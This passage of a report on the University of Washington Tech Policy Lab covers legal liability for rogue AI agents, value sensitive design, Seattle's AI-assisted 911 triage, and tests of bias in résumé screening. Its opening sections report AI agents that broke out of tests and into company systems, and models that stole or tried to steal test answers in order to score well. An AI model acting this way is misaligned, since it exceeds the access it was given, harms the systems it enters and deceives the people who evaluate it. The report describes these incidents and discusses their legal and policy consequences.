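Calo told AFP that a criminal case would probably fail. He said the company would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. Recklessness usually means only knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, so a prosecutor might not have to prove quite as much as he suggests. Still, the law leaves a gap, which Calo had hoped to fill in 2015 with a minor offence for people who put dangerous machines into use.

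He thinks a civil suit is more likely to succeed. OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent, but the next company could not, since showing that such an incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". This limits his old worry that emergence would leave nobody to blame, because once one machine has broken out of a test, people can predict that others might, even if they may be unable to predict exactly what a machine will do.

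A civil suit would be much easier to win under strict liability, because victims would not have to prove carelessness. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI carries some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can remove, and that the law should treat it like other ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with explosives. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Calo expects courts to refuse to do this under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence in how a company tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system, which is difficult while the industry has few settled safety practices for comparison. But Calo thinks negligence suits can push companies towards better testing, as they have in computer security.

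Porcaro is arguing about what courts should do and Calo is predicting what they will do, so both could be right. If they are, legislators would probably have to make the change. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators has called for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced AI.

Hugging Face said on July 31 that it would not take legal action for the time being. But a public-interest law group has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

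### Alarm or marketing?

In UW News' *Q&A* (2026), published that September, three of the lab's members said how alarming they found the break-ins. Roesner was somewhat alarmed because companies were building complicated, interconnected systems and running them without much of the usual safeguarding and auditing. Her alarm was not about a runaway AI, and she said the results had not surprised security experts. Caliskan, better known for her work on bias, similarly said that people should expect unforeseen exploits by default when a complex system has tools that let it interact with other complex systems.

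Calo was more suspicious of the companies. He wondered whether OpenAI wanted to show that its systems were as frightening as Anthropic's, and whether Hugging Face wanted to look important before Nvidia bought it. But he also called this sort of emergent behaviour concerning. When AI companies called for a slowdown in development that month, he questioned in *The Seattle Times* whether their motives were entirely benevolent, according to the Tech Policy Lab.

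Bender, the linguist among the lab's faculty associates, goes much further. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), she argues that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. She told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). In her view, the companies talk about threats to humanity to distract from the environmental damage and exploited labour behind their products. In September she and Timnit Gebru, who runs the research institute DAIR, published an opinion piece in *MIT Technology Review* that dismissed the summer's alarm. The Tech Policy Lab summarises the piece's message as "pure marketing". Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), a Turkish article with the same title as the opinion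 piece, argues that calling a model "out of control" makes the product seem responsible for what the company did.

Some prominent researchers take the danger much more seriously. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, has long warned that AI systems could take control from people. He worries, among other things, that training rewards models for scoring well instead of for helping people. Geoffrey Hinton, who did foundational work on neural networks, has warned about the security threats from the most advanced models. Chirag Shah, a Washington professor who also spoke to UW News, agreed with Hinton about those threats and half agreed with Gebru that the companies were creating a scare to distract people. He thought the two views were compatible.

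Bender is right that AI companies can profit from seeming dangerous, and her point about blame is a good one that fits Calo's interest in making companies pay. But the break-ins are hard to explain as marketing. According to Reuters reporting cited by Porcaro, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The models also got into real companies' systems, so the claims about their power now have evidence behind them, at least for hacking.

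The data reported stolen in the OpenAI case were answers to a test of hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that another model had tried to break into the institute's own systems to find answers to a test that was impossible to pass. Both cases are very close to the behaviour that worries Christiano, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems will take over, because a model can cheat on a test without wanting power or being able to keep it.

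## How does the lab bring human values into technology and policy?

A machine can work exactly as its makers intended and still harm people they never thought about. Value sensitive design is a method for identifying those people early. Friedman and her colleagues developed it in the 1990s, before the lab existed. She still works on it at the Value Sensitive Design Lab, a separate group she runs at the University of Washington with the information scientist David Hendry.

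In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2006) define a value as anything a person or group considers important in life. The definition is broad, but their projects focus on morally important values, such as privacy, fairness and trust.

The method combines three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom a technology affects, which values are at stake, and what a word like "trust" means in that setting. In an empirical investigation, they study the people involved through interviews, surveys or experiments, and compare what those people say with what they do. In a technical investigation, they look at how the technology itself helps or hinders a value. For example, blurring a video link between offices protects privacy but makes it harder for colleagues to see who is in. Designers go back and forth between the three,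 because a discovery in one often changes the others.

Direct stakeholders use the technology, while indirect stakeholders feel its effects without using it. One of Friedman's projects put large screens in windowless offices to show live video of a plaza outside. The office workers were direct stakeholders, and the people crossing the plaza were indirect stakeholders with an interest in not being on camera all day. Friedman and her colleagues call this kind of conflict between stakeholders' interests a value tension.

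An early test of the method dealt with cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. Friedman worked on it with Ed Felten, who later spoke for the White House at the lab's 2016 workshop. They first asked what informed consent would require online, and settled on five conditions. The site must disclose the likely benefits and harms, and the user must understand them. The user must also be competent to decide, be free from pressure, and have a clear chance to agree or refuse.

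The team then checked how well two popular browsers had met these conditions between 1995 and 1999. The browsers had begun to tell users more about cookies, but not what harm a particular cookie might do. They also still accepted every cookie by default, so new users agreed to everything without knowing it. The team rewrote part of the Mozilla browser to list each cookie in a sidebar as it arrived, with third-party cookies in red. Trials of the new design showed that the original five conditions were incomplete. People who face too many requests for consent stop reading them and click by rote, so the team added a sixth, minimal distraction.

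### An illustration: AI on Seattle's emergency calls

In June 2026 several members of the lab commented on an AI system that helps Seattle Fire Department dispatchers sort emergency calls. They did not publish a value sensitive design analysis of it, so the one below only illustrates how the method might apply.

The software comes from Corti, a Danish company. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that it has listened to every medical call to 911 since December 2023. When a caller's problem seems minor, the software prompts the dispatcher to transfer the call to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance right away. Dispatchers can ignore the prompt without penalty. The city's ambulance contractor runs the nurse line, and the city's time limits do not apply to ambulances that the nurses order.

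The dispatchers are direct stakeholders. Callers are closer to indirect stakeholders, because they never see the prompts, and the department did not tell them that software was listening. Other indirect stakeholders include patients who need someone else to call for them, the nurses in Texas, and anyone in Seattle who will need the next free ambulance.

The main tension is between that last group and the callers. Sending minor cases to a nurse keeps ambulances free for heart attacks, but a caller the system wrongly classifies as minor could wait for hours. In 2022, before the AI prompts began, a retiree named Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after being transferred to the nurse line. She later died without receiving care, according to a lawsuit by her estate.

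A system that listens to voices may also be unfair, because it may work less well for some voices than others. A city technology officer raised this concern in 2019, when the department was first experimenting with the software. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that she worried AI could worsen bias in life-or-death decisions. Her memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings before deploying AI on 911 calls* (2026). She recommended precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but the department apparently did almost nothing about them.

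An empirical investigation would measure how often the software picks the wrong callers, and whether it does so more often for people with strong accents or speech impairments. The figures the department has given do not answer either question. Transfers to the nurse line rose by 32% after the prompts began (Corti had announced 50%), but the increase does not show whether the right people were transferred. The department also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent, but its medical director said they had not. In May 2026 the department had no figures on whether callers were better off. Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* reports that by September, officials were telling the city council that the University of Washington was evaluating the program.

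Based on the work on cookies, a better way to get consent might be for the dispatcher to tell callers, just before a transfer, that software had suggested it. Callers could then decline and wait for an ambulance under the ordinary time limits, though some with minor problems would insist on an ambulance. Only people facing a transfer would hear this notice. A recorded notice at the start of each call would also disclose the AI, but it would use up time in an emergency, and callers would not be free to refuse because, as Calo pointed out, people call 911 when they have to.

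The department already offers patients a similar choice about another Corti product, which ambulance crews use to transcribe their conversations with patients in a trial that began in August. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) instructs crews to tell patients first, where possible, and not to use the software if a patient objects. Asking is easier in person than on an emergency line, and a poor transcript is less dangerous than a failure to send an ambulance. Still, patients currently have more say over transcription than over the software that may affect whether an ambulance comes.

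### Who settles a conflict between values?

This analysis does not determine how much risk to misrouted callers is acceptable. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible might tolerate a few bad transfers if they free enough ambulances, while someone who thinks every caller has a right to prompt help might not tolerate any. Several philosophers have raised this objection more generally. In *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (2018), Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren argued that designers cannot tell genuine moral values from mere preferences without an ethical theory, and that they should add one.

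Friedman and her co-authors accept part of the premise, writing that facts alone do not establish what ought to happen, so a survey of Seattle callers could not settle the matter. But they have not tied the method to one ethical theory. In *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) note that projects have drawn on diverse ethical frameworks, and they list value tensions and the ranking of values among the field's open problems. Brey (2009), a philosopher of technology, classes value sensitive design as an approach within computer science rather than ethics.

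Leaving the theory open is sensible for a method that people with different moral views have to share. But two competent teams could study Seattle's system, agree on all the facts, and make opposite recommendations. The method would at least require them to say what they had traded away, which the Fire Department did not do in public before it turned the system on.

Designers may also want more help than this. On a podcast that the lab publicised (Tech Policy Lab, *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators*, 2026), Friedman described engineers who object that they are technical people, not moral philosophers, and ask how they are supposed to know right from wrong. The new edition of her book with Hendry, *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2026), seems to be written for such readers. It adds eight practical exercises for classrooms and workplaces, new theory, and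 a worked account of the three investigations using robots in healthcare. MIT Press published it in April, and the lab announced it in September.

About 40% of the book's material is new, including five more methods, for a total of 22. In one of them, the values hierarchy, designers work down from a general value to specific norms and then to requirements an engineer can build. This makes it easier to see where a team has made a moral choice, though the team still has to make it. Three of the other new methods came from the Tech Policy Lab: a set of cards for thinking up security threats, Diverse Voices, and data statements. The book also treats technology policy as an area of application for the first time.

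### Diverse Voices

Another criticism is that researchers usually decide whose values count, since they choose which stakeholders to hear and how to interpret their answers. Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues argued in 2009 that the method's ready-made list of values could lead designers to look for those values and overlook what people actually cared about. In a 2021 article, Friedman and colleagues conceded that value sensitive design had "not directly addressed the issue of power", and that many projects had assumed existing policies and laws would support doing the right thing.

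Diverse Voices is a partial answer, designed for policy documents. Meg Young, Lassana Magassa and Friedman described it in *Toward inclusive tech policy design* (2019). It borrows from low-cost usability testing, where a few people try a product before launch to find its worst faults. The organisers start with a draft that is complete enough to criticise but still open to change. They identify groups that the technology could affect and that the draft's writers may have overlooked. For each group they recruit a panel of "experiential experts", who belong to the group or work with it. Each panel discusses the draft in a short, focused session. The organisers then compile the comments for the writers, who decide what to revise.

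The lab developed the method in 2015 on its own white paper about augmented reality, with separate panels on people with disabilities, people who were or had been in prison, and women. It next tried the method on a strategy document about automated driving, with panels on young people, people who do not drive, and people with extremely low incomes. Young and her co-authors found that both sets of panels identified significant shortcomings in the drafts, and that fixing these would reduce some of the harm to the groups concerned.

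The third case went further because the document belonged to a public body. Washington State's Access to Justice Technology Principles guide how the state's courts buy and use technology. In 2018 the lab ran panels on a proposed revision with immigrants, people from rural areas, people who had been in prison, and legal professionals. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *2018 Annual Report* (2018), the revisers responded by adding new principles on human touch and language access, among other changes. Human touch means keeping people involved where a court might otherwise leave someone to deal with a machine. The state Supreme Court adopted the revised principles in 2020.

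This is good evidence that panels can change a document. The two new principles appeared after the panels, and the lab attributes them to the panels' feedback. The published evaluations covered what panellists said and how drafts changed, but did not measure whether the changes helped people using the courts, such as whether a Spanish speaker now finds it easier to file a form. They also did not compare the panels with an ordinary public comment period, which might have produced some of the same suggestions. Friedman and Magassa, who helped invent the method, also wrote the evaluation of the Washington case.

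The method shifts power only a little. Organisers still pick the groups, a handful of panellists cannot speak for every immigrant or every former prisoner, and authors can ignore what they hear. But it costs little and gets criticism to authors while they can still use it. Seattle may soon have a suitable draft, since the mayor's office said in June that it was developing a public framework for how the city uses AI. Panels of people who depend on 911 could review the framework before it becomes final.

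### Data statements

Training data can also cause machine-learning systems to leave people out. A speech recogniser trained mostly on young Californians may work poorly for an elderly Scot, and the engineer who installs it may have no way of knowing why. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), Bender and Friedman proposed that anyone who publishes a language dataset should attach a structured description of whose language it contains and how it was collected.

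The original form starts with why the curators chose these texts and which variety of a language they contain, since "English" could mean many things. It then covers the speakers, including their age, gender, ethnicity, first language and social class, and has similar questions about the annotators, who label the data. Other fields cover when and where the speech or writing took place, whether it was spontaneous, its intended audience, genre and topic, the quality of any recording, and any older datasets included. Bender and Friedman also suggested a summary of 60 to 100 words for papers that use the dataset.

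The questions about annotators matter because labels depend on who assigns them. One of the paper's worked examples is a set of tweets labelled for hate speech. If annotators do not know a dialect well, they may mark friendly banter as abuse, and a filter trained on their labels will delete it. A company could learn of this risk from a data statement before using the filter on speakers of that dialect, though the statement would not correct the labels.

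The form has changed with use. The lab ran a workshop at a language-resources conference in 2020, which led to a second version and a writing guide in 2021. Angelina McMillan-Major, a linguist who had joined the project as a student, worked on both. A third version followed in 2024, and its guide covers how to create a dataset as well as how to document one, according to the Tech Policy Lab.

The idea of data statements seems to have spread. McMillan-Major helped design the template that Hugging Face offers for describing datasets, and authors using the main peer-review system in computational linguistics are asked whether they have documented the languages and demographic groups in their data. But both are looser than a full data statement, and other researchers proposed similar documentation at about the same time, notably Timnit Gebru and colleagues in *Datasheets for Datasets*. The lab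 can fairly claim to have helped make documentation a normal expectation among language researchers, though it is harder to show that many people fill in its own form.

Large language models present a more basic difficulty, because nobody can give the age and first language of everyone who wrote the web pages in a modern training set. In 2021, Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell concluded that developers should collect no more data than they can document. The leading AI companies have not accepted this limit.

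That points to a wider weakness of value sensitive design, since companies and agencies do not have to act on it. Friedman and colleagues include uptake by industry among their eight challenges. They also admit that early projects such as the cookie study mainly showed that the method was possible, and they ask researchers to collect failures as well as successes so that others can learn when it works. Seattle's 911 system could go into such a collection. The technology officer identified a fairness problem and suggested remedies four years before the live prompts began, which is roughly what the method asks for, but she lacked the power to make the department act on them.

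### Testing résumé screeners for bias

Documentation can warn that a system may be biased, but measuring the bias requires testing. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Caliskan tested three openly available models for bias in hiring. These models turn text into long lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, so an employer can use them to rank résumés by how closely they match a job description.

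Wilson and Caliskan took more than 500 real résumés and more than 500 job descriptions across nine occupations. They varied only the first name on each résumé, using 120 names that Americans tend to associate with Black or white men or women, so any consistent difference in ranking had to come from the name. They made over three million comparisons.

The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of the tests and Black-associated names in 9%. They favoured men's names in 52% and women's names in 11%. In comparisons that combined race and gender, the models never preferred names associated with Black men to names associated with white men, but they often preferred Black women's names to Black men's. An audit that checked only for bias against women could therefore miss the bias against Black men, who fared worst.

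These percentages are shares of statistical tests, not of rejected applicants, so they do not mean that 85% of employers or decisions favour white candidates. Wilson and Caliskan did not test any employer's actual hiring system, which might hide names or combine the ranking with other information. The models are also old by now, and newer ones could be better or worse. The study would be easy to repeat on them.

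In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Caliskan and two colleagues examined employers' common defence against such findings, that a person makes the final decision. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, some with recommendations from a simulated AI whose racial bias the researchers controlled. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants went along with it up to 90% of the time. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made them 13% more likely to pick candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but much of the problem remained.

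The Seattle Fire Department relies on the same defence, stressing that a dispatcher makes every decision. Dispatchers have training and protocols that the participants lacked, and they may be better at overruling a bad suggestion. But they sent about a third more calls to the nurse line once the prompts began. Perhaps they had been sending too few before, or they now defer to the software too readily. To find out, the evaluators would have to track what happened to the callers.
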